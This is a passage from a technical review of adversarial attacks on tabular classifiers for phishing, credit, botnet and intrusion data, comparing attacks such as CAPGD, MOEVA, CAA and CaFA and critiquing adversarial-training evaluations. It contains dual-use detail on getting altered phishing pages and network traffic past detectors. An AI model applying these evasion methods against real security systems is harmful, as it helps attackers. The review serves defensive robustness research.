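| LCLD, TabTransformer | 27.1% | 44.4% | 38.3% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| LCLD, RLN | 0.2% | 1.1% | 5.3% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
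| LCLD, TabNet | 6.3% | 7.3% | 30.4% | 10.8% | 33.1% |
| WiDS, TabNet | 10.2% | 42.3% | 10.1% | 17.5% | 20.7% |

Adaptive steps matter most on URL and WiDS. Repair matters only on LCLD, which has exact formulas that repair can restore. URL has only inequalities and if-then rules, so repair changes nothing there.

Removing a starting point also removes one of the attack's two runs, so the last two columns reflect the loss of both that start and a second try. The experiment does not isolate the effect of momentum. No single part explains the difference from CPGD, because even the weakest of these variants left TabTransformer with 34.6% on URL, far below the 91.9% under CPGD.

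### Why gradients fail on the botnet table

CAPGD changed no predictions on CTU for any of the five models. MOEVA reduced TabNet's accuracy on the same dataset from 96.1% to zero, so valid adversarial rows existed within the budget, but CAPGD found none of them.

To find out why, Simonetto and colleagues split CTU's 360 relation rules into four groups and ran CAPGD with only some of the groups in force. Two groups contain one equation each, one for packets sent and the other for packets received. These equations require two sums over a total of 90 features to be exactly equal. The third group contains the 34 limits on bytes per packet, and the fourth contains 324 inequalities, such as a minimum not exceeding a maximum.

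| Rules in force | VIME | TabNet | RLN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 360 | 95.1% | 96.1% | 97.8% |
| Sent-packets equation only | 95.1% | 96.1% | 97.8% |
| 34 packet-size limits only | 0.0% | 31.4% | 75.3% |
| All 324 inequalities only | 95.1% | 95.3% | 97.2% |
| Half of the inequalities | 93.2% | 84.5% | 94.9% |
| A tenth of the inequalities | 11.3% | 43.0% | 85.2% |

A single equation stopped the attack completely. A gradient step changes most of the 90 features by different amounts, so the two sums in the equation are no longer equal. A penalty can bring them close without making them equal. CAPGD's repair cannot restore equality either, because it works only when the left side of the equation is a single feature.

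The inequalities block the attack because there are so many of them. If an altered row had a 99% chance of satisfying each rule, independently of the others, it would have a 72% chance of satisfying 32 rules but only a 4% chance of satisfying all 324. The real rules are not independent, but the measured accuracies follow the same pattern. Removing any one group from the full set made no difference to CAPGD, because the remaining groups still blocked it.

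MOEVA avoids this problem by starting with a population of identical copies of the original, valid row and altering them without having to change every feature. In each generation, it mixes features from pairs of rows, mutates some of the movable features, and ranks the results by the model's score for the true class, the distance from the original, and the total penalty. A mutation outside the 90 features leaves the packet equation exactly satisfied. The search needs the model's output scores and the penalties, but no gradients.

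MOEVA needs time to work. In the main experiment it ran for 100 generations and left RLN with 94.0% accuracy on CTU, which looks like strong robustness, but accuracy fell to 24.1% after 200 generations and to zero after 1,000. VIME's accuracy fell from 40.8% to 0.2%.

TabTransformer and STG stayed above 95% even after 1,000 generations. The number of rules does not explain this, because CAPGD also left both models above 94% when only the packet-size limits applied.

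### Changing linked features together

An older attack suggests that gradients can be useful on botnet data after all. In *FENCE*, Chernikova and Oprea (2019) designed the features that the CTU table later reused and an attack that keeps the row valid at every step. At each iteration, FENCE finds the modifiable feature with the steepest gradient. If that feature belongs to a family of linked features, the attack changes one representative of the family and recalculates the others to match. If the new row is too far from the original, the attack halves the change until the distance is within the limit.

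FENCE turned a botnet sample from "malicious" to "benign" by adding 12 network connections. The models, budgets and exact rules differed from those in the later CTU experiments, so the success rates are not comparable. Still, the contrast suggests CAPGD failed because it changes all the features at once and deals with broken rules afterwards. But FENCE requires someone to write the update procedure for each family of features by hand, whereas CAPGD and MOEVA need only a list of rules.

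### CAA and the effect of the budget

Across all tables and models, CAPGD flipped 477 original rows that MOEVA did not, and missed 953 that MOEVA flipped. Simonetto and colleagues therefore combined the two into the constrained adaptive attack (CAA), which runs CAPGD first and then MOEVA on the rows that CAPGD did not flip.

CAA saves time by running CAPGD, the faster attack, before MOEVA. Against RLN on LCLD, CAPGD took 1 second, CAA took 10 and MOEVA took 50. But on CTU, where CAPGD achieves nothing, CAA took slightly longer than MOEVA alone. CAA was the strongest attack, or tied for strongest, on 19 of the 20 models. The exception was STG on LCLD, where a slower search attack called BF* did better by 0.6 percentage points.

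CAA can also attack tree ensembles through MOEVA. It reduced XGBoost's accuracy from 68.3% to 9.1% on LCLD, but only from 97.3% to 76.3% on CTU.

The next table shows the robust accuracy of all 20 neural models under CAA at four L2 budgets. All had standard training. (A later section covers CAA against adversarially trained models.)

| Table and model | Clean | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
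|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 31.5% | 8.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| URL, RLN | 94.4% | 36.5% | 10.8% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| URL, VIME | 92.5% | 69.7% | 49.5% | 15.9% | 0.4% |
| URL, STG | 93.3% | 81.4% | 58.0% | 16.1% | 0.0% |
| URL, TabNet | 93.4% | 21.9% | 11.0% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| LCLD, TabTransformer | 69.5% | 23.8% | 7.9% | 2.2% | 7.1% |
| LCLD, RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
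| LCLD, VIME | 67.0% | 17.0% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| LCLD, STG | 66.4% | 59.5% | 53.6% | 38.5% | 48.9% |
| LCLD, TabNet | 67.4% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| CTU, TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% | 86.5% |
| CTU, RLN | 97.8% | 95.2% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| CTU, VIME | 95.1% | 56.1% | 40.8% | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| CTU, STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| CTU, TabNet | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
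| WiDS, TabTransformer | 75.5% | 61.9% | 45.9% | 22.6% | 2.6% |
| WiDS, RLN | 77.5% | 69.8% | 60.9% | 41.5% | 2.2% |
| WiDS, VIME | 72.3% | 61.4% | 50.3% | 27.8% | 8.4% |
| WiDS, STG | 77.6% | 70.3% | 63.8% | 50.2% | 7.8% |
| WiDS, TabNet | 79.7% | 29.4% | 5.3% | 1.9% | 5.2% |

On URL and WiDS, the budget matters a great deal, and a ranking of models at one budget may not hold at another. On URL, STG is by far the most robust model at a budget of 0.25, but its robustness falls to zero at 5. On CTU, the budget makes little difference for most models because the attacks are limited mainly by validity and search time.

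The budget also determines which kinds of feature can change. The 2021 framework scales every feature to between 0 and 1. If the later experiments did the same, flipping a yes-or-no feature requires a budget of 1 and switching a one-hot category requires 1.41. In that case, CAA could change only numerical features at budgets of 0.25 and 0.5, and the experiments did not test the models' robustness to a changed category.

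### Why accuracy sometimes rises at the largest budget

When the budget grows from 1 to 5, robust accuracy rises for five of the models, including from 38.5% to 48.9% for STG on LCLD. A perfect attack could not produce this rise. Like BIM in the previous section, CAA is failing to find rows at the larger budget that it found at the smaller one.

Simonetto and colleagues point to rules that contradict each other far from the data. One LCLD rule sets a feature equal to a number of records divided by a number of months. Suppose the highest ratio in the training data is 2, and a range rule caps the feature at that value. An attack with a large budget might raise the records to 30 and cut the months to 5. The feature would then have to equal 6, which is above the cap, so no value can make the row valid. Such conflicts are rare near the original row.

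CAPGD's step size may add to the problem. At a budget of 5, the first step has length 10, while the longest possible change to LCLD's 28 movable columns is only about 5.3 if they run from 0 to 1. In ten iterations, the attack can halve its step at most five times before the last move, so its shortest possible step is about 0.31, compared with about 0.03 at a budget of 0.5.

MOEVA can also lose successful adversarial rows it has already found. Against TabTransformer on LCLD, running it for 1,000 generations instead of 100 raised robust accuracy under CAA from 7.9% to 10.5%. The researchers argue that the search discarded valid adversarial rows while balancing its three measures. When the population was ten times larger, MOEVA's success rate rose steadily with more generations, but the run took 3.4 times as long.

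If attacks that succeed at a smaller budget also counted as successes at larger budgets, robust accuracy would not rise with the budget. Counted this way, STG's robust accuracy on LCLD at a budget of 5 is at most 38.5%.

### Rules mined from the data

All these attacks need a person to write down the rules. CaFA, by Ben-Tov and colleagues, extracts them from the training table instead. It looks for denial constraints, which are combinations of conditions that no pair of rows may satisfy together. For example, if two loans have the same rate and term, the larger loan may not have the smaller instalment. The mining algorithm allows exceptions in up to 1% of pairs, so a few odd records do not eliminate a useful rule.

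CaFA then attacks in two stages. The first, TabPGD, is a version of PGD that keeps features within their ranges and types at every step. It moves each numerical feature in proportion to that feature's range and rounds whole-number features. For a categorical feature, it adds up the gradients over all iterations and picks the category with the largest total. An optional addition, CWL0, runs TabPGD repeatedly and freezes the feature that contributes least each time, so that the attacker has to make fewer changes.

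In the second stage, a solver moves the row to a nearby point that satisfies the mined rules. It allows as few features as possible to change, starting with those under the fewest restrictions, and never more than half of all features.

The next table shows the share of test rows that were valid after each attack and that a multilayer perceptron misclassified. The first line gives the model's error rate without any attack.

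| | Phishing | Bank marketing | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack: misclassified rows | 5.3% | 11.0% | 13.9% |
| PGD | 0.3% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| PGD, then solver | 2.3% | 14.1% | 8.5% |
| CPGD | 3.4% | 10.9% | 25.4% |
| MOEVA | 43.5% | 8.8% | 20.5% |
| CaFA without CWL0 | 67.0% | 28.4% | 32.5% |
| CaFA with CWL0 | 58.5% | 27.3% | 32.4% |

CaFA performs best on all three datasets. The solver is much more useful after TabPGD than after plain PGD, because TabPGD's rows are closer to valid. On the phishing dataset, TabPGD alone made the model misclassify 99.8% of rows, but only 19.3% of rows were both misclassified and valid. The solver raised that share to 67.0%, though it also undid about a fifth of the misclassifications.

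These rates include rows the model already misclassified. Subtracting all of those gives a lower bound on the share of correctly classified rows that CaFA flipped, which is 65% for phishing, 20% for bank marketing and 22% for Adult. However, a better-tuned attack might succeed more often, because TabPGD takes 100 steps of ε/100 from a random start, and the theory section showed that a total length of ε is too short to reach the best edge from every start.

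The mined rules are also an imperfect test of validity. On the bank table, 11.7% of unaltered test rows broke at least one of them. When the researchers corrupted rows in ways that known rules forbid, the mined rules caught 75.1% of them.

In a small case study, Ben-Tov and colleagues ran CaFA on the features of 11 live phishing pages, then tried to edit the pages by hand to match the result. They got about 55% of the pages past the detector. For one page, they made the address one character longer, replaced a digit and added an email function to a part of the code that never runs. The page looked the same and still worked.

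In this study, the mined rules worked no better than changing as few features as possible. The rules did not include subtle dependencies, such as those between the proportions of different kinds of link, so the solver's corrections sometimes created new impossible combinations of values.

### How the treatment of invalid rows changes a score

AURORA, a testing tool by Silva and colleagues, lowers an attack's score gradually rather than counting every invalid row as a failure, which would treat trivial and absurd violations alike. It measures how far the attack typically moves a row, adds a penalty for invalid categories, and compares the total with a threshold based on the data. Below the threshold, the attack's misclassification rate counts in full. At twice the threshold, it counts for a tenth, and its weight keeps falling beyond that.

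They tested it on CatBoost, a tree ensemble trained to detect network intrusions from four features. Trees have no useful gradient, so all the attacks used search. One attack, HopSkipJump, needs only the predicted class. Its original form changed the prediction for 81.8% of rows, but it wrote values as high as 247,739 into one-hot columns that should contain 0 or 1. The typical distance was 147, compared with a threshold of 4, and the adjusted rate was 0.12%. A version that restored valid categories and whole numbers at the end changed the prediction for 42.9% of rows, and AURORA left that figure unchanged.

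AURORA also combines three measures into a robustness score from 0 to 100. CatBoost scored 65 on average and 13 in the worst case against the attacks adapted to tables. It scored 83 and 73 against the original versions, because their many invalid successes hardly counted. Silva and colleagues warn that the higher scores come from unsuitable attacks and could mislead a user into trusting the model.

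However, the worst-case scores exaggerate the effect of validity. Only the adapted set includes A2PM, an attack designed for tables that changed 89.2% of predictions. Without A2PM, the adapted attacks would give a worst-case score of about 56 instead of 13. In addition, one of the three measures, the relative loss of accuracy, is not adjusted for distance, and it accounts for nearly all of the 27 points the model lost under the original attacks.

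AURORA's adjusted rate is also hard to interpret because it scales an attack's whole rate by a single factor, apparently based on a median distance. An attack that produced valid flips for 40% of rows and flips with very large distances for the other 60% could end up with a rate near zero, whereas counting valid flips directly would give 40%. AURORA's validity check covers only categories, so it does not penalize a row that breaks a relation between numerical features.

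Both scoring methods give a model a higher score when the attack is weak. On CTU, TabNet would have a robust accuracy of 96.1% if measured with CAPGD, although MOEVA can fool it on every row.

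## Adversarial training tested with the attacks used to train it

Researchers most often test adversarial training on tables by taking a model with standard training, like those in the last two sections, retraining it on rows generated with FGSM or PGD, and then attacking it with FGSM or PGD again. They usually report a sharp fall in the attack success rate. In several studies, however, the attack rows were built to fool a different model, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. In one study where the attack probably did target the defended model, it still changed the predicted class of about two thirds of the correctly classified rows.

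### Success rates before and after training

*Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (Rajhans and Khawarey, 2026) trained small multilayer perceptrons on two security tables, one of 11,000 phishing and legitimate web addresses and the other, UNSW-NB15, of 175,000 network connections. For the defended versions, it added rows perturbed by FGSM with a budget of 0.05 to each training batch. It attacked the models at ten budgets from 0 to 0.3 and reported the accuracy averaged over that range.

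Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, used 82,332 connections from UNSW-NB15 to compare a standard perceptron with two defended ones. ADVNN combines adversarial training with extra loss terms, and LARAR, their own method, also weights each hidden layer by how much the attack shifts its output. The attack budget during training rose gradually from 0 to 0.3.

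For credit data, Niewzwaag and colleagues made a fifth of the training rows adversarial, with a perturbation budget of 0.1. Their attacks changed only loans that went bad, to push the model towards predicting repayment, so the success rates below cover only those loans.

All three studies used L-infinity budgets. The security studies standardised their features, and the credit study used min-max scaling. Most of the success rates are converted from accuracy or, for the credit study, from the share of bad loans that the model caught.

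| Study and data | Defended model | Training budget | Test attack and budget | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajhans and Khawarey, phishing | Perceptron | FGSM, 0.05 | FGSM, average over 0–0.3 | 91% | 89% | 33% | 20% |
| | | | PGD, average over 0–0.3 | 91% | 89% | 21% | 2% |
| Rajhans and Khawarey, UNSW-NB15 | Perceptron | FGSM, 0.05 | FGSM, average over 0–0.3 | 74% | 73% | 9% | −7% |
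| | | | PGD, average over 0–0.3 | 74% | 73% | 1% | −26% |
| Nasir and colleagues, UNSW-NB15 | ADVNN | PGD, up to 0.3 | FGSM, 0.3 | 94% | 95% | 87% | 72% |
| | | | PGD, 0.3 | 94% | 95% | 91% | 70% |
| | LARAR | PGD, up to 0.3 | FGSM, 0.3 | 94% | 95% | 87% | 67% |
| | | | PGD, 0.3 | 94% | 95% | 91% | 65% |
| Niewzwaag and colleagues, Lending Club | Logistic regression | FGSM, 0.1 | FGSM, 0.1 | 83% | 83% | 14% | −18% |
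| | Neural network | FGSM, 0.1 | FGSM, 0.1 | 82% | 84% | 11% | −26% |
| | Transformer | FGSM, 0.1 | FGSM, 0.1 | 83% | 85% | 13% | −35% |

A negative rate means the model classified more rows correctly under attack than without one. A competent attacker would never produce that result, because every budget allows leaving the row unchanged, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. On UNSW-NB15, the defended model's measured accuracy under FGSM averaged 78%, but its clean accuracy caps the true figure at 73%. The gain over the undefended model's 67% is at most 6 percentage points, rather than 11.

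That study is also inconsistent about the size of the improvement, which is up to 9% in the abstract but up to 19 points in the results. Its UNSW-NB15 model had also learned its task much less well than the networks of Nasir and colleagues, which were about 94% accurate on data from the same source.

LARAR's lead of about 5 points over ADVNN is hard to attribute to its main idea, which is to penalise the shift in each layer. The method multiplies each layer's shift by an adjustable weight and adds the product to the loss. But both weights fell from 1 to about −19 during training, and a negative weight rewards shifts instead of penalising them.

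### The full grid on credit data

Niewzwaag and colleagues also tested FGSM-trained models with PGD and PGD-trained models with FGSM. The next table shows the share of bad loans each model caught, averaged over five folds of the data.

| Model | Training | Unaltered rows | FGSM rows | PGD rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Standard | 75.6% | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| | FGSM | 72.8% | 86.2% | 86.2% |
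| | PGD | 73.5% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Neural network | Standard | 76.5% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| | FGSM | 71.1% | 89.8% | 89.9% |
| | PGD | 70.9% | 91.7% | 92.0% |
| Transformer | Standard | 75.8% | 65.9% | 65.9% |
| | FGSM | 68.8% | 92.7% | 92.6% |
| | PGD | 71.0% | 95.0% | 94.9% |

FGSM and PGD give identical results on logistic regression, as they should on a linear model when PGD has enough steps. If FGSM training had caused catastrophic overfitting in the neural network or the transformer, the FGSM-trained model would fail under PGD. The grid shows no such gap, but this is little evidence against overfitting because the attacks do not seem to have been generated against the defended models.

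The logistic regression results prove this for the linear case. FGSM on a linear model moves every attacked loan towards "repaid" or, if clipping stops it, leaves the loan where it was. If the researchers had computed FGSM against the defended logistic regression, the share of bad loans caught could not have risen above 72.8%, but it rose to 86.2%. The test rows must have come from an attack on another model, most likely the one with standard training. This fits the description of the experiment, in which each trained model faces the same five kinds of test set.

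The defended logistic regression evidently treats the old attack's changes as a sign of default. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain their high scores similarly, saying that the attacks shift the movable features by a fixed amount and the retrained model learns to recognise the shift. But if a change pushes a linear model's score towards rejection, the opposite change pushes it equally far towards acceptance, provided the features have room to move. An attacker who recomputed the gradient would find that change at once.

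Clean performance again limits the real gain. The FGSM-trained neural network catches at most 71.1% of bad loans under a proper attack, compared with 67.8% for the undefended network under FGSM. The improvement is therefore at most about 3 points, compared with 22 in the raw figures.

FGSM training also made the transformer worse at catching unaltered bad loans. It caught 68.8% of them, down from 75.8%, even though its clean accuracy rose from 82.6% to 84.6%. It gained accuracy by approving more applicants, most of whom repay. A borrower likely to default would therefore have a better chance of approval from the defended transformer with an honest application than with the old attack.

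The same weakness appears when the corruption doesn't follow the attack's fixed pattern. When the researchers corrupted rows at random, by setting numerical features to their lowest or highest value and swapping categories, the FGSM-trained models caught 67% to 71% of bad loans, while the undefended models caught about 74%.

A replication on loans from Prosper, another lending platform, has the same problem. The FGSM-trained neural network had a ROC AUC of 0.705 on unaltered rows and 0.811 under FGSM, so it appeared to rank applicants better when the attack had altered the bad applicants' rows.

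### How old rows inflate the gain

The three-feature lender from the theory section shows how reusing rows can create an apparent defence out of nothing. Its score was 1.5 − 4(income) + 5(debt) − 2(tenure), and it rejects applicants with positive scores. Suppose retraining produces a new score:

−1.3 + 2(income) + 5(debt) − 4(tenure)

The new model now treats higher income as a warning sign, because the altered applications in its training data overstated income. At a budget of 0.06, the two models give these scores:

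| Application | Income | Debt | Tenure | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.55, reject | 0.55, reject |
| FGSM against the original model | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.46 | −0.11, accept | 0.13, reject |
| FGSM against the retrained model | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.37, reject | −0.11, accept |

Retraining changed the direction an attack must take but left the distance to the decision boundary the same. The absolute weights sum to 11 in both models, and an attack with a budget of just over 0.05 flips the prediction of either one. The defence appears perfect when tested on the old altered row because that attack succeeds before retraining and fails afterwards. To succeed against the retrained model, the attacker only has to report 6,000 dollars less income instead of 6,000 dollars more.

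Nasir and colleagues provide a rough measure of this effect on real data, because they also ran a transfer attack, using rows built on a surrogate model. Adversarial training cut the transfer attack's success rate by 24 percentage points, from 84% against the undefended network to 60% against ADVNN. It cut FGSM's success rate by 15 points, from 87% to 72%.

Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore recommend testing defended models with adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. For FGSM and PGD, this means at least recomputing every gradient after training has finished. The loop in the theory section recomputes gradients during training, but a separate test script can still load adversarial rows saved from the old model.

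### Near-perfect defences

Some of the highest reported robustness comes from tests that did not attack the defended model directly. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) generated adversarial rows against one feed-forward network and used them to test fifteen intrusion detectors. An adversarially trained ensemble reduced the average attack success rate from 41% to 3%. This ensemble classifies traffic as normal, attack or adversarial, and an attack succeeds only if the row is classified as normal. The ensemble can therefore score well by recognising patterns specific to rows generated against that one network. The result is informative about an attacker who has only that network as a surrogate and does not adapt, but not about a white-box attacker.

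Gurung, Ghimire and Amsaad (2025), in *Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training*, report an even larger change for XGBoost on NF-ToN-IoT-v2, a table of over 13 million network records. FGSM reduced the undefended model's accuracy from 95.4% to 39.4%. After they added rows perturbed with FGSM to the training data, accuracy was 94.6% under FGSM and 95.3% on clean data. The attack's success rate therefore fell from 59% to about 1%.

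But XGBoost is a tree ensemble and has no useful gradient, so FGSM computed on it could not have reduced accuracy to 39.4%. The attack direction must have come from some other model or estimate, which Gurung and colleagues do not identify. The defended ensemble may have learned only to recognise rows shifted in that direction. A search attack on the retrained trees would be a better test.

On NSL-KDD, an older intrusion dataset, *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports that an ensemble with adversarial training detected 100% of FGSM attacks. This is less impressive given the study's results on UNSW-NB15, where a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a row by the most similar training rows, had a better F1 score (which combines missed attacks and false alarms) than the defended ensemble in every condition, including FGSM. A nearest-neighbour classifier has no gradient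 for FGSM to follow, so those rows must also have been generated against a different model.

*STS-AT* describes its tests as white-box and reports accuracies of 97.3% under FGSM, 96.8% under PGD and 97.1% under DeepFool after training on several attacks. The DeepFool figure is suspicious because DeepFool keeps going until the prediction changes, so it should defeat almost any differentiable model unless a limit on its steps stops it. The high accuracy is more likely to mean that the test used old adversarial rows, or that the attack stopped early, than that the model was robust.

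Rows from a trained generator can leave a recognisable signature too. *Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses a neural network to generate rows close to the detector's decision boundary. Every detector trained without these rows failed completely under attack. A multilayer perceptron trained with them scored more than four times as high on one class of intrusion under attack as it did with no attack. The study warns that the perceptron may have memorised the generator's signature.

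A high score can also reflect a weak attack. *AI-driven cybersecurity framework for anomaly detection in power systems* reports that adversarial training raised a network's accuracy under FGSM, with a budget of 0.02, from 95.15% to 99.39%. The test set had 495 rows, so the network made 24 errors before adversarial training and 3 after. The undefended network made about one error without any attack, so FGSM had flipped its prediction on fewer than 5% of the rows.

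### PGD runs that stop short

Both security studies in the first table used PGD with ten steps of 0.01, the setting from the theory section that moves a feature by at most 0.1. This limit shows in the phishing results, where FGSM with a budget of 0.3 reduced the undefended model's accuracy from 91% to 30%, while PGD with the same budget reduced it only to about 72%. If PGD started at the original row, its results should stop changing once the budget passes 0.1. Accuracy would fall from 91% to 72% over the first third of the budget range and then stay there, averaging about 75% over the whole range. Rajhans and Khawarey report 76% for this experiment.

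They attribute PGD's weakness to its projection step and the scaling of the features. But a row that has moved by only 0.1 is still well inside the boundary at 0.3, so the projection has nothing to correct. PGD's 2% success rate against the defended phishing model therefore only measures the model's robustness to changes of up to 0.1. FGSM, which used the whole budget, had an average success rate of 20%.

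The attack settings of Nasir and colleagues are harder to interpret. Their PGD starts at a random point and takes ten steps of 0.01, which on a linear model would have only about 31% of the effect of FGSM at a budget of 0.3. Yet PGD did better than FGSM against the undefended network, so either that network's loss surface is strongly curved or the test used longer steps than stated. Against both defended networks, FGSM did slightly better than PGD, so a longer PGD run would probably find more adversarial rows. Nasir and colleagues used the same PGD settings in training, so their defended networks may never have been trained on the worst rows within the budget.

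The problem also occurs in work on clinical data. *Sex-Stratified Machine Learning for the Prediction of Post-COVID Condition*, a study of 1,006 hospital patients, describes PGD with a budget of 0.3 as a strong attack, but the attack takes 20 steps of 0.01, so it can move a row at most 0.2 from its original position.

Adequate settings take little extra effort. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) used 40 steps of a quarter of the budget each, which add up to ten times the budget. The credit study's 40 steps of 0.01 add up to four times its budget of 0.1, so its PGD was long enough, whichever model it targeted. None of the three studies in the first table lists restarts among its settings.

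### Which columns moved, and how often the test was run

The credit study has the most realistic rules about features. Its gradient attacks could change only income, the debt-to-income ratio, the card balance and the share of the credit limit in use, so no categorical feature ended up with a fractional value. This restriction weakened the attack. FGSM at a budget of 0.1 reduced accuracy to about 81%, compared with 77% when it could change every column. However, the study did not link the columns, so the attack could change income and the debt-to-income ratio separately, even though a higher income should lower the ratio by an exact amount.

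The two security studies applied no comparable restrictions. Nasir and colleagues converted categories such as the network protocol to numbers and standardised them, so an attack could move a connection part of the way from one protocol to another. Rajhans and Khawarey let all the features change and present the result as an upper bound on what an attacker could do. Letting all the features change is reasonable for that purpose, but their attack stops at a third of its budget, so it does not give an upper bound.

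A common compromise in intrusion detection is to perturb only the features that malicious traffic doesn't need in order to work. *An enhanced ensemble defense framework for boosting adversarial robustness* does this with 100 iterations of PGD, although it generates the adversarial rows on a substitute network.

Whether runs were repeated is less of a concern than which rows were chosen. Rajhans and Khawarey averaged over three random seeds, and Niewzwaag and colleagues over five folds, while Nasir and colleagues give a single figure for each model. With over 16,000 test rows, chance differences in which rows were chosen are unlikely to explain LARAR's lead over ADVNN, but variation between training seeds might. Averaging cannot fix a biased test, and all five folds of the credit study contain the same impossible improvement under attack.

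### Budgets above the training budget

Few of these studies show what happens when the attacker exceeds the budget used in training. Rajhans and Khawarey tested the phishing model at up to six times its training budget of 0.05, but they report only average accuracy for the defended version, so its accuracy at the largest budget, 0.3, can only be roughly estimated. The undefended model's accuracy under FGSM fell from 91% to 30%. A straight-line decline would average 60.5%, close to the reported 61%. If the defended model's accuracy also fell in a straight line, its average of 71% implies about 53% at a budget of 0.3. The attack success rate would then be roughly 40%, compared with 67% before adversarial training. If accuracy instead held steady up to the training budget and then fell in a straight line, it would have ended near 46%.

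Results for malware detectors show a steeper decline. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tests several forms of adversarial training on detectors designed to adapt as malware changes. PGD got every sample past the undefended detector at both budgets tested, 2/255 and 8/255. Training at 2/255 substantially reduced the attack's success rate at that budget, but at 8/255 the attack still succeeded on every sample against one version of the defence. Against another version, trained on rows that maximise the detector's loss, it succeeded on an average of 70% of samples at a threshold that flags 2% of harmless software. Training this version at 8/255 instead reduced that rate to 9%.

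These figures suggest that protection can depend heavily on the training budget. Models trained at 8/255 generally also did better against the weaker attack, so underestimating the attacker did more harm than overestimating it in that experiment.

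## Adversarial training tested with stronger attacks

Adversarial training can protect a tabular model against a stronger attack than the one used in training, but the benefit varies widely between models. On LCLD, the credit dataset, it cut the attack success rate from 88.6% to 4.9% for one network, but only from 96.4% to 84.1% for another. Some of the models with the highest robust accuracy flag nearly every row, which makes them useless as classifiers.

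Adversarial training is the most common defence in tabular research, and Dyrmishi and colleagues counted 18 studies that tested it. The most demanding tests come from the group that designed CAA, an attack that combines gradients with genetic search and succeeds only when it produces a valid row. Simonetto and colleagues introduced CAA in 2024 and used it to attack models trained with PGD. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy expanded the tests to more than 200 models, adding a malware table and several kinds of synthetic training data. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* later adopted CAA because it subsumed the other attacks then available and came with ready-made datasets and rules.

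### Training with PGD, testing with CAA

CAA builds its altered rows against the defended model itself, which avoids the main flaw of the tests in the previous section.

PGD does not enforce validity constraints, but this matters less in training than in an attack, because a model that resists every change within a perturbation budget also resists the valid ones. In practice, though, PGD can miss damaging rows, and neither study reports the perturbation budget it used for training.

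The table gives results at an L2 budget of 0.5. "Clean" and "under CAA" are accuracies on the attacked class only (phishing addresses, bad loans, botnet traffic, patients who died), before and after adversarial training. The success rates can be calculated from these accuracies.

| Table and model | Clean, before | Clean, after | Under CAA, before | Under CAA, after | Success rate, before | Success rate, after |
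|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 93.9% | 8.9% | 56.7% | 90.5% | 39.6% |
| URL, RLN | 94.4% | 95.2% | 10.8% | 56.2% | 88.6% | 41.0% |
| URL, VIME | 92.5% | 93.4% | 49.5% | 69.8% | 46.5% | 25.3% |
| URL, STG | 93.3% | 94.3% | 58.0% | 90.0% | 37.8% | 4.6% |
| URL, TabNet | 93.4% | 99.5% | 11.0% | 91.8% | 88.2% | 7.7% |
| LCLD, TabTransformer | 69.5% | 73.9% | 7.9% | 70.3% | 88.6% | 4.9% |
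| LCLD, RLN | 68.3% | 69.5% | 0.0% | 63.0% | 100% | 9.4% |
| LCLD, VIME | 67.0% | 65.5% | 2.4% | 10.4% | 96.4% | 84.1% |
| LCLD, STG | 66.4% | 15.6% | 53.6% | 12.1% | 19.3% | 22.4% |
| LCLD, TabNet | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 99.4% | undefined |
| CTU, TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 0% | 0% |
| CTU, RLN | 97.8% | 97.3% | 94.0% | 97.1% | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| CTU, VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 94.0% | 57.1% | 1.2% |
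| CTU, STG | 95.3% | 95.1% | 95.3% | 95.1% | 0% | 0% |
| CTU, TabNet | 96.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 100% | not meaningful |
| WIDS, TabTransformer | 75.5% | 77.3% | 45.9% | 65.1% | 39.2% | 15.8% |
| WIDS, RLN | 77.5% | 78.0% | 60.9% | 66.6% | 21.4% | 14.6% |
| WIDS, VIME | 72.3% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 52.1% | 30.4% | 27.7% |
| WIDS, STG | 77.6% | 62.6% | 63.8% | 45.2% | 17.8% | 27.8% |
| WIDS, TabNet | 79.7% | 98.4% | 5.3% | 58.4% | 93.4% | 40.7% |

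On URL, the success rate fell for all five models, but CAA still got about two in five phishing addresses past TabTransformer and RLN. On LCLD, the defence worked very well for TabTransformer and RLN but hardly at all for VIME. Neither study explains why VIME gained so little. Either a training attack too weak for VIME or gradient masking during training would produce this pattern.

VIME did much better on CTU, where the attack success rate against it fell from 57.1% to 1.2%. In the experiments described earlier, PGD produced no valid rows on this botnet table, so the model seems to have learned to resist valid attacks by training on invalid rows. However, CAA's search ran for only 100 generations, too few to expose the weakness of the undefended RLN on the same table.

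TabularBench's code example scales numerical features to between 0 and 1 and one-hot encodes categories. If the experiments used the same preprocessing, a budget of 0.5 is too small to change a category, and the table shows resistance only to changes in numerical features.

### Where the two studies disagree with their own numbers

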